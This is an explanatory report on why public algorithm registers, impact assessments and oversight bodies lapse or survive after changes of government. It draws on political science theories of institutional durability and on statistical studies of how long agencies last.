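# Why algorithmic safeguards lapse after changes of government or leadership

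## The safeguards, the kinds of turnover, and what counts as a lapse

Governments use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, whose claim looks fraudulent and where to send police. An algorithmic safeguard is any standing arrangement meant to keep a public body's use of such systems visible, assessed or supervised. The usual ones are public registers, compulsory impact assessments, and offices or boards required to review the systems. Most are less than ten years old. Some have survived a change of government, mayor or minister largely intact, while others have closed, shrunk, gone out of date or never opened. A change of government sometimes causes these failures, but safeguards also weaken while the same people stay in office.

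### Registers, impact assessments and oversight bodies

An algorithm register, also called an inventory or repository, is a published list describing the algorithmic or AI systems that a public body uses, usually with one entry per system. The United Kingdom's register, for example, has a record for the Home Office's Complexity Application Routing Solution, which routes applications according to their complexity. The Open Government Partnership, a network of governments and civil-society groups, describes British records as having two tiers. The first briefly explains what the tool does and why officials use it, and the second gives the technical specifications and the data. According to the UK government press release that lists the Home Office tool, records also cover how risks are handled and the role of trained staff in the final decision. Entries let applicants and journalists learn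 that a tool exists, which is often hard to find out otherwise.

Registers vary a good deal in depth and in who pays for them. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) compared three. A Chilean university ran one at its own expense, with 101 tools and up to 19 fields for each. The European Commission's had 1,666 cases and 46 fields. The UK government's had nine tools at the time, but up to 72 fields. The information that registers have in common is fairly basic. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) found that every national and transnational inventory it compared gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, but only the American one had a field for how to appeal.

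An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire that officials complete before they use a system. The answers determine the system's risk rating and the precautions it needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is compulsory for Canadian federal departments. Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines requirements such as the kind of peer review the system needs and how far a human must take part in decisions. Departments complete the form at the design stage and again before launch, and publish the result. The Secretariat's information office maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance, so it is the safeguard's host, meaning the unit that runs it and pays its staff.

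An oversight body is an office, officer, board or regulator whose job is to review how a government uses algorithms. These bodies are now the most common of the three safeguards. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) counted 30 of 36 member countries with either a regulator or an ethics advisory body for AI, up from 24 of 33 in 2023, whereas 14 required a risk assessment before deployment and six had an open register. Most of the bodies (27 of the 30) write guidance, and fewer audit or enforce. That difference probably affects whether a body survives a change of government. Portugal's monitoring committee is the country's competent authority under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, so a government that closed it would have to name another. Japan's review council on human-centred AI makes non-binding recommendations, and a government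 might well be able to stop convening such a council without breaking any rule.

### Why they appeared, and how many there are

The first wave of safeguards came between about 2018 and 2020, as automated decisions spread through public services faster than public knowledge of them. When the Open Government Partnership announced *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector*, the first global study of the new policies, it cited systems that predict future criminals, determine welfare entitlements and detect unemployment fraud, and growing evidence that such systems can do harm and lack transparency. Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in 2019. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. In December 2020 a presidential order told American federal agencies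 to list their AI uses. A census that year had found 157 uses in 64 of 142 agencies.

Writers on the subject usually cite 69 active repositories worldwide. The figure comes from a draft survey that the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, published in May 2024 and that the OECD's site carries as *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025). The draft listed 79 repositories, including those still under construction and those no longer available. The final version, *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), came out in November 2024 and listed 83, of which 75 were active. The United States had 37 of the active ones, the Netherlands 14, France four and Colombia three. Universities, civil-society groups and companies published 13 of the 83, so not all of them are government safeguards.

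No later count seems to use the same rules. Das and Guha searched in June and July 2026 and assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries, but left out registers belonging to single cities or agencies. About three-fifths of the records came from the American and Dutch inventories.

Only 4 percent of the 83 repositories in the survey were deactivated, a figure best read as a minimum for one kind of lapse. The survey's criteria explain much of why it is so low. To be listed, a repository had to be reachable online and give minimal details of the systems it covered, so a page that nobody had updated for two years would still count as active. Registers that vanished before anyone compiled a list are also likely to be missing.

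### Who can undo a safeguard, and how quickly

A safeguard's legal basis is whatever obliges officials to keep it. The AI Now Institute, a partner in the global study, described a range from legally binding commitments to high-level principles and voluntary guidelines. This report distinguishes five levels.

| Legal basis | Example | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | France's 2016 Digital Republic law, under which certain public bodies must publish the rules of their main algorithms | The legislature | Months or years, in public |
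| Cabinet-level policy | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The ministers of the Treasury Board, or officials who act for them | Weeks or months, without a vote in Parliament |
| Executive order | The US order of December 2020 on federal AI inventories | The sitting president | A day |
| Guidance | The UK's transparency standard, as it applies outside central government | The department that issued it | Days |
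| Voluntary promise | The transparency standard shared by cities in the Eurocities network | Whoever made it | At once, and without any announcement |

These speeds are rough, and they apply to deliberate repeal. A safeguard can also lapse without repeal if officials stop following it, and a statute does little to prevent that unless somebody checks compliance.

Cabinet-level policy is also easier to change than the name suggests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Approval of proposed amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a briefing note, went for decision in February 2023 to the Secretary of the Treasury Board, a senior civil servant and not a minister. When officials can amend a policy without a political fight, they can keep it up to date, but they can also weaken it.

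A new leader may choose not to revoke a predecessor's safeguard. Donald Trump signed the American inventory order in the last weeks of his first term. Joe Biden could have cancelled it on taking office but did not, and Congress later wrote an inventory duty into the Advancing American AI Act. The inventory therefore had a stronger basis at the 2025 change of president than at the 2021 one, and any comparison of the two has to allow for that.

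A safeguard can be mandatory for some public bodies and voluntary for others. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme. According to government guidance on the standard, the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would be required to use it, while other public bodies are only "encouraged" to complete records. A ministry that stops publishing records therefore breaches a government-wide policy, but a town council that stops does not. A fair test of the standard's durability would assess the two groups separately.

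### Four events that people run together

Turnover, strictly, is a change of the people in charge. The largest kind is a change of governing party, as in the United Kingdom in July 2024 or the United States in January 2025. The new party brings a different programme and, with a majority in the legislature, can repeal statutes. A new leader of the same party inherits most of the programme and often much of the cabinet, as when Mark Carney succeeded his fellow Liberal Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Canada in March 2025. The new leader can still drop a predecessor's favourite projects and may want to.

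A change of minister is a smaller event than a change of government, and it can happen several times in one parliament. The programme stays the same, but the one politician who cared about the safeguard may be gone.

Reorganising departments moves offices without necessarily changing who holds them, so it is not turnover. Rishi Sunak created the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, when he had been prime minister for over three months and his party had governed since 2010. For a small unit, a reorganisation may well be more dangerous than an election, because it directly affects the unit's budget, reporting line and website.

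These events tend to happen together. An election that brings in a new party also brings a new leader and new ministers, and often reorganized departments within the year, so any of these changes could explain a lapse in the following months about equally well. Cases in which only one of them occurred are more useful for identifying the cause. Coalitions also make turnover harder to classify. Germany's Social Democrats, for example, lost the chancellorship in May 2025 but stayed in the cabinet, so whether a safeguard came under a new governing party depends on which ministry ran it.

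### Five forms of lapse and their signs

A safeguard lapses when it loses its effect, and there are quieter ways for that to happen than closure.

Abolition is the clearest kind of lapse, marked by a closing notice, a revocation, or at least a known end date. Peljto and colleagues note that Mission KI, one of five German initiatives that publish information about AI systems, has not operated since December 2025. A known end date does not prove abolition, though, because a fixed-term project also ends on a set date, even if no minister opposes it.

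In absorption, a safeguard's tasks pass to a larger unit, and it loses its separate staff, name or head. The sign is a transfer order, the document that moves the functions and budget. Observers are most likely to disagree about this form, because the work may improve inside a large, well-funded department or become a low priority, and the order doesn't show which will happen.

Under neglect, the duty formally remains, but officials stop adding, updating or checking records. The usual evidence is the date of the last entry, though an old date may only mean that the body has bought no new systems or has moved its records to a national register. The evidence is firmer where the rules set a review schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to review each impact assessment on a schedule and when the system changes, so an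 outsider who knows the schedule can tell when a review is late.

Narrowing is harder to see, because the safeguard stays in place and may even grow. Its definitions change so that it covers fewer systems or officials have fewer questions to answer. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) followed the same systems from one yearly inventory to the next. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025, and agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. The total number of entries still rose from 710 to 3,611 over the three inventories studied.

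The definitions in a safeguard determine which systems it covers, and they can narrow it even when nobody intends that. In the UK, the duty to publish covers tools that deal directly with the public or have what the government calls a "significant influence" on decisions with public effect, so coverage depends heavily on how officials interpret "significant". A government that replaced the word "algorithm" with the AI Act's definition of AI could narrow coverage further. The European Commission's guidelines on that definition give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI, and critics cited by Peljto and colleagues worry that registers would also drop rule-based systems that score people or test their eligibility.

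A non-start is a safeguard that a government announces or enacts but that never comes into operation. A missed deadline is a sign of one. EU member states had to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act by 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some states had not completed the formal designations a week before the deadline. A late safeguard may still start, so distinguishing a delay from a non-start requires checking again about a year later.

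### Whether turnover caused the lapse

A safeguard that fails after an election may have been failing before it. Suppose a register gains 24 new entries in one year, 12 in the next, 6 in the year before an election, and 3 in the new government's first year. The number of new entries halved each year, so the drop after the election continues the earlier trend. A researcher who compared only the last two years would miss this and might attribute the drop to the change of government.

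Each case needs the safeguard's condition before and after the change, and a comparison with a similar safeguard that went through no such change. The simplest estimate is a difference in differences, which is the fall in new register entries where turnover happened minus the fall over the same months where it did not. This is the most one can credit to the turnover, and only if the two safeguards would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is a large assumption when there are few comparable registers.

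Good comparisons are scarce, but some are usually available. One is the same kind of safeguard in a neighbouring country or city that held no election. Another is a safeguard under the same new government that has a different legal basis, which helps show whether the law or the politics mattered more. A third is an unrelated duty of the same host, such as publishing spending data. If the host fell behind on that at the same time, the cause was probably a staff shortage rather than a decision to target its algorithm register.

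Even comparing systems before and after a change of government can be hard. The American inventories have no identifiers that last from year to year, and agencies rename systems. Das and colleagues therefore linked entries by title and description and manually checked the likely pairs. They did not treat an unmatched entry as a discontinued system, since an agency might have merged it, split it or moved it to another bureau. A researcher who skipped that step and counted disappearances after a change of president would report many that never happened.

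Colombia shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change of government caused a safeguard to lapse. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena report that its Ethical Framework Monitoring Dashboard has been unavailable since May 2023 because the government failed to renew the software licence needed to display it. Nine months earlier, Gustavo Petro had replaced Iván Duque, a president of a rival party. Software licences run out under every government, so it would help to know whether officials were still updating the dashboard in Duque's final year and whether anyone under Petro decided against renewal. A rough comparison is a second Colombian repository, on the state's open-data portal, which was showing warning messages by April 2024. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena thought it too might become unavailable. Together, the two cases look more like generally poor upkeep than a decision about algorithms, but that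 does not excuse the new government, which was in charge of both sites by then.

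## Theories of why public institutions outlast their founders

Political scientists studied why some public bodies and reforms survive a change of government long before any government kept an algorithm register. Their theories differ on when a safeguard should fail. If rival parties dismantle each other's work, lapses should cluster in the months after a change of governing party. If safeguards fade because nobody depends on them, or because the rules stay the same while the technology changes, the decline should begin earlier and continue through elections with little sudden change. Most of the evidence for these theories comes from American agencies, tariffs, tax law and health insurance, so applying them to algorithm registers requires some guesswork.

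### Founders who expect to lose power

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that founders design public bodies with their own defeat in mind. A group in power can set up whatever agency it likes, but "it does not own what it creates", as Moe puts it in a line quoted in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001). The next government takes over the same legal powers and can use them to cripple or close the agency. Founders therefore build in defences at the start, a practice political scientists call insulation.

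Moe lists several defences that founders can use. They can write a detailed statute that fixes the agency's mandate and procedures, and hire professionals, who tend to guard their own autonomy. They can also limit politicians' powers of oversight, put the agency in a friendly part of government, and give the courts a larger role. For an algorithm register, this might mean a law that lists the fields of every entry, a home in the national audit office instead of a minister's digital unit, and a right for affected people to sue over a missing record. All of these defences also constrain the founders. Moe thinks this explains a good deal of what is slow and awkward about American bureaucracy.

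The defences work only if the next government cannot easily repeal them. *Power and Political Institutions* (Moe 2005) explains why repeal is hard in the United States. Opponents can block a bill at many stages, known as veto points, so creating an agency takes a strong coalition. A weaker coalition can protect the agency, and its members need not be the people who founded it. In a parliamentary system, one majority usually controls both the government and the legislature, so repealing a law is about as easy as passing it. A statute should therefore protect the American inventory better than it would a British or Canadian register. The Netherlands probably falls in between, since several coalition parties would have to agree to a repeal.

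Political losers also help shape the design of public agencies. Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of student notes on Moe's 1989 chapter, quotes his account of what an agency's opponents ask for: rights to take part and to appeal, chances to delay, and "objective" assessments of the effects of the agency's decisions. An algorithmic impact assessment fits that description quite well, and it slows down the department that wants to use the algorithm. Departments are then the assessment's natural opponents, and their officials mostly keep their posts when ministers change. The pressure against the assessment would be much the same before and after an election, and a new government would matter only if it gave in more readily.

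### When insulation is worth its price

Rui de Figueiredo, of the University of California at Berkeley, objected that Moe treats electoral uncertainty as fixed, although some groups expect to return to power soon and others may never return. He built a formal model to find out which groups would accept the drawbacks of insulation.

Two parties, A and B, compete for power in an endless series of terms. A wins each term with probability γ. The winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to remove its rival's. A programme is worth 1 per term to its party if it stands alone, β (between 0 and 1) if both programmes stand, and nothing once the rival has removed it. Parties value each later term at δ times the one before. The first time a party wins, it may insulate its programme. The rival can then never remove it, but its value permanently falls to a fraction α of what it was.

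Suppose A is in power and expects B to remove its programme at the first chance. Without insulation, A gets 1 now and 1 in every later term that it wins. With insulation it gets α now, α in the later terms that it wins and αβ in those that it loses. Adding up the discounted terms, and assuming that B does not insulate, A should insulate when

α > (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δγ + δβ(1 − γ)).

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so all later terms together weigh nine times as much as the present one. β is 0.6, and insulation reduces the programme's value by 30 percent, so α is 0.7.

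| | Weak founder, wins one term in five | Strong founder, wins four terms in five |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff without insulation | 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 |
| Payoff with insulation | 0.7 + 9 × 0.476 = 4.98 | 0.7 + 9 × 0.644 = 6.50 |
| Insulation pays if α exceeds | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The weak founder does much better by insulating, and would still gain if insulation destroyed 60 percent of the programme's value. The strong founder loses by insulating, because it expects to be in office most of the time and would give up some of the programme's value every term for protection it rarely needs. The decision therefore depends more on electoral weakness than on uncertainty itself. In the published version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), de Figueiredo concludes that the conditions for insulation are rare.

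When Congress created a radio regulator in 1927, broadcasters and listeners both wanted one and nobody expected a hostile majority later, so Congress gave it wide discretion and little protection. Tariffs, by contrast, were contested, and each party reversed the other's when it could. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in only five. Of eight major tariff laws between 1890 and 1934, seven moved rates in the governing party's usual direction. In 1934 the Democrats, who had usually been the losing party, protected their policy by handing tariff-setting to the president, whom they expected to favour freer trade than Congress did, whichever party he came from.

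The radio case looks closer to the first algorithmic safeguards. Around 2019 few organised groups opposed them, so founders had little reason to spend political effort on a statute, and many chose a policy or a promise instead. The lack of early opposition would then have left the safeguards exposed to later governments. The American inventory is only weak evidence against Moe's theory. Donald Trump ordered it by executive order just after losing an election, when, on Moe's account, he should have wanted the strongest protection available. With only a few weeks left in office, however, he had little chance of getting a statute through Congress.

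De Figueiredo has a separate model for parliamentary systems, where founders cannot insulate their programmes and each party can only choose whether to leave the other's alone. In the model, each party respects its rival's programme as long as the rival has always respected its own, and after one breach removes it at every opportunity. A party that keeps this truce gets β every term, while one that breaks it gets 1 now and 1 in each later term that it wins. The truce holds if β exceeds both 1 − δ + δγ and 1 − δγ, where δ is the weight a party gives the next term relative to the current one and γ is one party's chance of winning each term. With an invented δ of 0.9, β must exceed 0.55 when the parties are evenly matched and 0.82 when one of them wins four terms in five. An invented β of 0.6 therefore sustains the truce in the first case but not the second. Parties that expect to alternate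 in power have a reason to preserve each other's programmes that a dominant party lacks.

A rival's algorithm register is only a small burden on a new government, so β is probably high and the truce should be easy to keep. If so, outright repeal will be uncommon in countries where power alternates, and most common where a dominant side returns to power after a rare defeat. The model does not explain neglect, because a programme in it is either in place or gone. It is also hard to test. *Strategic Delegation*, which describes an experiment with American state legislators, notes that political scientists disagree about how to measure both electoral uncertainty and insulation.

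### Who would lose if a register closed

According to its publisher, Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after enactment, and finds that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement and change the politics around it. People adapt to the reform, invest in it and then defend it, a process political scientists call policy feedback. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) uses airline deregulation as the example of a reform that lasted. The old regulator closed, and investors put money into airlines that could exist only under the new rules, so restoring the old rules would have hurt people with the means to object.

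Feedback can also work against a reform. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts check whether a policy can pass but rarely ask whether it will build supporters or enemies afterwards. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has built both. Congress created it in 1965, and its beneficiaries have defended it ever since. In 1988 Congress added new benefits, but older people had to pay the premiums at once for benefits that would come later, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts. This delay contributed greatly to the protests that led Congress to repeal the law.

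Officials do the work of describing their systems in an algorithm register at the start, while any benefit comes later and goes to other people. If a register closed, a few researchers, journalists and campaigners would lose a source. The host's staff would lose work, but they are too few to be much of a lobby. Suppliers that had already prepared their paperwork might lose an advantage over newcomers. The people with most at stake are those whom the systems assess, such as benefit claimants and visa applicants, but few of them are likely to know that the register exists. Das and Guha also found that entries seldom tell people how to appeal.

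Impact assessments are more embedded in departments' routines, since a project in Canada needs a completed one before launch. This may make them look better protected than they are. Project managers complete the questionnaire only because a rule requires it, and many might be glad to see the rule go. A more useful test is whether anybody outside the host would lose something they value if the safeguard ended. Auditors who plan inspections from a register would, as would lawyers who cite its entries in appeals, or a finance ministry that checks it before approving spending on new systems.

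Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), warn against expecting too much from either supporters or clever design. Successors can repeal a law, starve it of resources or pass a new policy that makes it ineffective, and only repeal needs a vote on the law itself. They also show that a reform can be undermined without a change of party. The American tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes. George H. W. Bush was vice president when it passed, but after winning the presidency in 1988 he no longer cared about the principle and pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

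A reform can also survive but do very little. *Quest for Durability*, a chapter on climate policy, counts a policy as durable only if it survives political trouble without becoming less effective. By that standard, a register that has had no new entries for two years has already failed, even if it is still online.

### Change without repeal

Other scholars think most institutional change falls between survival and abolition. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that small steps can transform institutions. In displacement, a rival arrangement gradually replaces the old one. In layering, reformers add new rules to existing ones until the additions matter more. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world around them does. In conversion, people in charge use the same rules for a new purpose.

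These kinds of institutional change match the forms of lapse only in part. Displacement often ends in abolition, for instance when a country closes its own register because a European database has made it redundant. Layering can end in absorption, as when a government sets up a large AI office above a small algorithm unit, gives the new work to the office, and later moves the unit's staff there too. Such a merger can remove a body's identity but keep its functions. Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* notes that in 1999 the American government folded two agencies into the State Department, one for public information abroad and one for arms control.

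Drift corresponds to neglect and to some cases of narrowing. For example, if a register's entry form suits systems that score applicants, the register will cover less of what officials use as they come to rely on general-purpose chatbots, even if nobody changes its rules. Deliberate narrowing, in which a new government rewrites the definitions, is closer to displacement. The theory has no good match for non-starts because it is about institutions that already operate.

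Conversion is also missing from the five forms. A government could keep every entry in an AI inventory, and add thousands more, while using the inventory mainly to advertise how fast departments are adopting AI. None of the usual signs of lapse would appear. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to make the general point that oversight can survive in form while serving a successor's different ends.

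James Mahoney and Thelen later proposed, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), that the kind of change depends on how easily defenders can veto a change to the rules and how much room officials have in interpreting and enforcing them. Where vetoes are strong, loose rules favour drift and tight rules favour layering. Where vetoes are weak, loose rules favour conversion and tight rules favour open replacement.

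On this view, the legal basis of an algorithmic safeguard helps predict how it will fail. A statute with a vague definition should be hard to repeal but easy to ignore, so neglect is the main danger. Canada's directive is detailed but easy to amend, so a government would probably narrow it by openly rewriting it. A voluntary standard is easy to change and to reinterpret. If drift is the main process, the number of new entries should decline over years, and an election should have little effect on the rate of decline. A sharp drop in the first months of a new government, after a steady record, would be evidence against drift.

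### Many readers, few disclosers

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines policies that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as restaurant hygiene grades and company accounts. Of these theories, theirs is the closest to what a register does. In their account, disclosure changes behaviour only if readers find the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation notices and responds. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles worked well because diners saw the grade on the door as they chose where to eat.

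Disclosure rules burden a small number of disclosers, who have to collect the facts and may lose customers, so they have good reason to press for weaker rules. The benefit is spread thinly over many readers, and hardly any of them gains enough to lobby for better ones. Governments tend to pass disclosure rules after a scandal, when the public is briefly paying attention, and the rules then decay unless something offsets this imbalance. Organised readers can offset it. American company accounts have become more thorough over the decades partly because investors and analysts have a financial stake in them. Disclosers who look good by comparison can help too.

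Government registers start from a worse position than restaurant grades. A diner can go elsewhere, but a claimant cannot pick another benefits office, so the office does not face the usual pressure of losing customers. The remaining pressure comes from complaints, press coverage, litigation and questions from legislators, all of which depend on a few persistent people. The agencies that publish are also part of the government that decides whether to keep the register, so a ministry that dislikes publishing can raise it with colleagues, while a restaurant that dislikes its grade has to lobby the city.

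If this is right, departments should add fewer entries to the register whenever its host stops chasing them, whichever party governs. Entries should recover after scandals more than after elections. Departments should also be slowest to list the systems that would embarrass them most, so the number of entries can grow while coverage remains poor. Unlike Moe's theory, this one does not require a hostile successor. Turnover still matters in one way, because a new minister who did not live through the scandal that produced the register may see the burden of keeping it but not the reason for it.

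### Should a safeguard outlast its founders?

There is a serious case against treating durability as success. People vote governments out partly to change what those governments did. An outgoing party that locks in its register decides how the next government will spend money and staff time, and that government's voters never agreed to this. Moe makes a similar point about public agencies in general, arguing that the winners impose them on everyone and the losers cannot walk away as they could from a bad contract.

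A new government's right to change policy comes from elections, and a government that hides its use of algorithms weakens those elections by making it harder for voters to judge what it is doing. This is a partial argument for keeping safeguards after a change of government, but it supports disclosure in general more than any particular form of it. A new government may reasonably disagree with its predecessor about whether a register entry needs ten fields or 72, or whether a meeting scheduler needs an impact assessment.

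Stephenson (2008) finds that, except in special cases, partly insulating officials from politicians serves majorities better than not insulating them at all. This holds even if responsiveness to the majority is the only thing that matters and officials are neither responsive nor especially expert. An elected president's views almost always fall to one side or the other of the typical voter's, and partly insulated officials add inertia, so policy swings less far with each president. The argument supports moderate protection for a safeguard, but not protection so strong that no government can change it.

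Obsolescence is probably the more pressing worry in this field. Rules written around 2019 were designed for systems that score, rank or flag people, and officials now use language models that draft letters and summarise case files. A safeguard that ministers can amend in weeks can keep up with this change, but one fixed in detailed legislation may not. In de Figueiredo's model, α represents this drawback, which seems likely to grow as the technology changes faster. Durability is also not good in itself. Airline deregulation lasted partly because it abolished a regulator that had lasted for decades.

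How a safeguard ends therefore matters. If a government announces a repeal, gives its reasons and says what will replace the safeguard, voters and legislators can contest the decision. If the safeguard lapses through neglect, they have nothing to contest, because nobody has to announce it, and an official who stops updating a register may not think of that as a decision. The democratic defence of undoing a predecessor's work therefore justifies open repeal much better than neglect.

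One case can fit two of these theories, so the last column of the table gives an observation that would count against each.

| Theory | Prediction for algorithmic safeguards | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political uncertainty | Electorally weak founders choose a legal basis that is hard to undo, and it protects best where a bill has many veto points | Safeguards with a statute lapse after a change of party as often as those without one |
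| Truce between rivals | Where power alternates evenly in a parliamentary system, new governments leave existing safeguards alone | Frequent repeals by new governments that expect to lose office again soon |
| Policy feedback | Safeguards last if people outside the host would lose something by their closure | Registers with organised users close as often as registers without them |
| Gradual change | Decline starts before an election, and the legal basis affects whether it takes the form of neglect or rewriting | A sharp drop at turnover after years of steady entries |
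| Disclosure | Entries fall when the host stops chasing departments, and recover after scandals | Departments keep publishing for years with nobody prompting them |

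## Statistical studies of how long public bodies, laws and city reforms last

There seem to be no survival studies of algorithm registers, which is unsurprising because fewer than a hundred registers exist worldwide. But researchers have tracked about 3,000 American and British agencies and spending programmes, more than 800 policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected, and 73 small reforms in American cities. Their results differ on how much a change of government matters, partly because the researchers counted different things as an ending.

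### The yearly risk of closure

Most of this research uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body closes in a given year if it was still open when the year began. In an invented example where the rate is 3 percent every year, about 74 percent of bodies (0.97¹⁰) remain after ten years. If two of those years follow a change of government and have a rate of 12 percent, about 61 percent remain (0.97⁸ × 0.88²), wherever in the decade the two years fall.

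A steady risk of 4.9 percent a year would also leave 61 percent of bodies open after a decade. Researchers therefore need to know the year each body closed, not just how many survived, to tell a risk that rises after elections from one that is constant. Even if turnover raises the risk sharply, it may still explain only a minority of closures. In the example, the risk quadruples after a change of government, but of the 39 bodies in every hundred that close, 26 would have closed anyway.

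The main agency studies use a Cox model, which has the form

risk at age t = baseline risk at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Each x describes the body or its circumstances. For example, x₁ might be 1 in years when the president comes from a different party than the president at the founding, and 0 otherwise. The researcher can estimate the b's without assuming how the baseline changes with age. If b₁ is 0.52, the risk in such years is multiplied by exp(0.52), or about 1.7, which is called the hazard ratio. A risk of 3 percent would become about 5 percent. The estimate also includes bodies still open when the study ends, counting the years they have existed so far.

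### American agencies under friendly and hostile presidents

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the first of these studies, compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. It found that only 27 of 421 (6 percent) had closed and concluded that agencies are generally durable. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this comparison misses every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Because the 421 do include the agencies that opened after 1923 and survived, 6 percent is too low.

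Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the federal government's official directory. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. He gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. On average, a little under four in every hundred open agencies closed each year.

An agency counted as closed if it ended along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Neither a new name alone nor the transfer of a whole agency into a larger one counted as a closure. Some absorptions therefore appear in the data as closures and others as survivals.

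An agency's risk of closure was about 67 percent higher in years when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was founded. This applied to every year under a rival president, 46 percent of all the yearly observations, and not only to the months after an inauguration. Lewis estimated the effect of a new administration separately and found that it raised the risk by about a quarter, though the evidence was weak. Hostility seems to have mattered more than the disruption of a handover, so an agency that survived a new president's first year was not yet safe. A new majority in the House of Representatives had no reliable effect by itself, but the risk more than tripled when full control of the government passed from one party to the other.

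Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action. Multiplying the ratio for a rival president by the ratio for a statute gives 1.68 × 0.48 = 0.81, so in Lewis's model a statutory agency under a rival president was still at lower risk than an executive-created agency under a friendly one. The model assumes that a statute protects equally well under rival and friendly presidents. Congress may also tend to write statutes for agencies that already have broad support, which would explain some of the apparent protection.

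The Bureau of Agricultural Economics may be the closest precedent in Lewis's article for an unwelcome register, because it produced information. Its cotton price predictions annoyed members of Congress, and the racial overtones of a community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative lobby, had consistently opposed it. The election of the Eisenhower administration gave these existing opponents an ally with the power to act, and the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and moved its work to two other services.

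The American AI inventory would be awkward to code on Lewis's scheme. Donald Trump signed the founding order in 2020, so the scheme would count Joe Biden's years as risky and the years after Trump's return in 2025 as friendly. Dating the inventory from the later statute could reverse the result. Party labels are a poor guide to hostility when both parties have helped create a safeguard.

### British bodies and the missing party effect

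A British government with a majority faces fewer obstacles than an American president, so a change of party should put public bodies at greater risk in Britain. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this with data from 1985 to 2008 on 723 arm's-length bodies, including regulators, grant-giving councils, tribunals and advisory committees. Of these, 420 closed. Britain is also a better comparison than the United States for Canada, another parliamentary system, and to a lesser extent for the Netherlands, where coalitions govern.

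Greasley and Hanretty treated a body as closed when it disappeared from two successive editions of the government's directories, and then checked parliamentary records and the press. They counted mergers and replacements as closures because outsiders have to judge the new body afresh. When the Horticultural Development Council took over the Apple and Pear Research Council's work in 2003, they counted only the Apple and Pear Research Council as closed.

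To measure hostility, the study placed each year's government on a left–right scale, using an automated analysis of its budget speeches, and calculated its distance from the government that had founded the body. Distance had almost no estimated effect. The hazard ratio for one standard deviation was 1.001, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.89 to 1.12, which rules out a large effect. This is good evidence that governments did not single out bodies founded by ideologically distant predecessors. It is weaker evidence about the months after an election, because the governing party changed only once in those years, in 1997.

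The table compares the two studies. Yearly closures are the number of closures divided by the number of years observed, and a ratio below 1 means a lower risk.

| | American agencies, 1946–1997 | British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Closures per hundred bodies a year | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Ratio for a hostile government | 1.68 (president of another party) | 1.00 (per standard deviation of distance) |
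| Ratio for a right-wing government | 1.46 (Republican president) | 1.19 (per standard deviation to the right) |
| Ratio for a stronger legal form | 0.48 (statute, not executive action) | 0.54 (executive body, not advisory committee) |

Much of the gap in the first row probably comes from differing definitions. Greasley and Hanretty counted every merger and included advisory committees, which Lewis left out.

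They offer three explanations for the lack of a party effect. British governments may not design bodies to favour their own side. Parties may leave each other's bodies alone for fear of retaliation, as in de Figueiredo's truce. Or bodies may follow a new government's wishes so closely that closing them would achieve nothing. If the last explanation is right, a safeguard could survive a change of government because it no longer constrains the people in power, and the survival figures would not show this.

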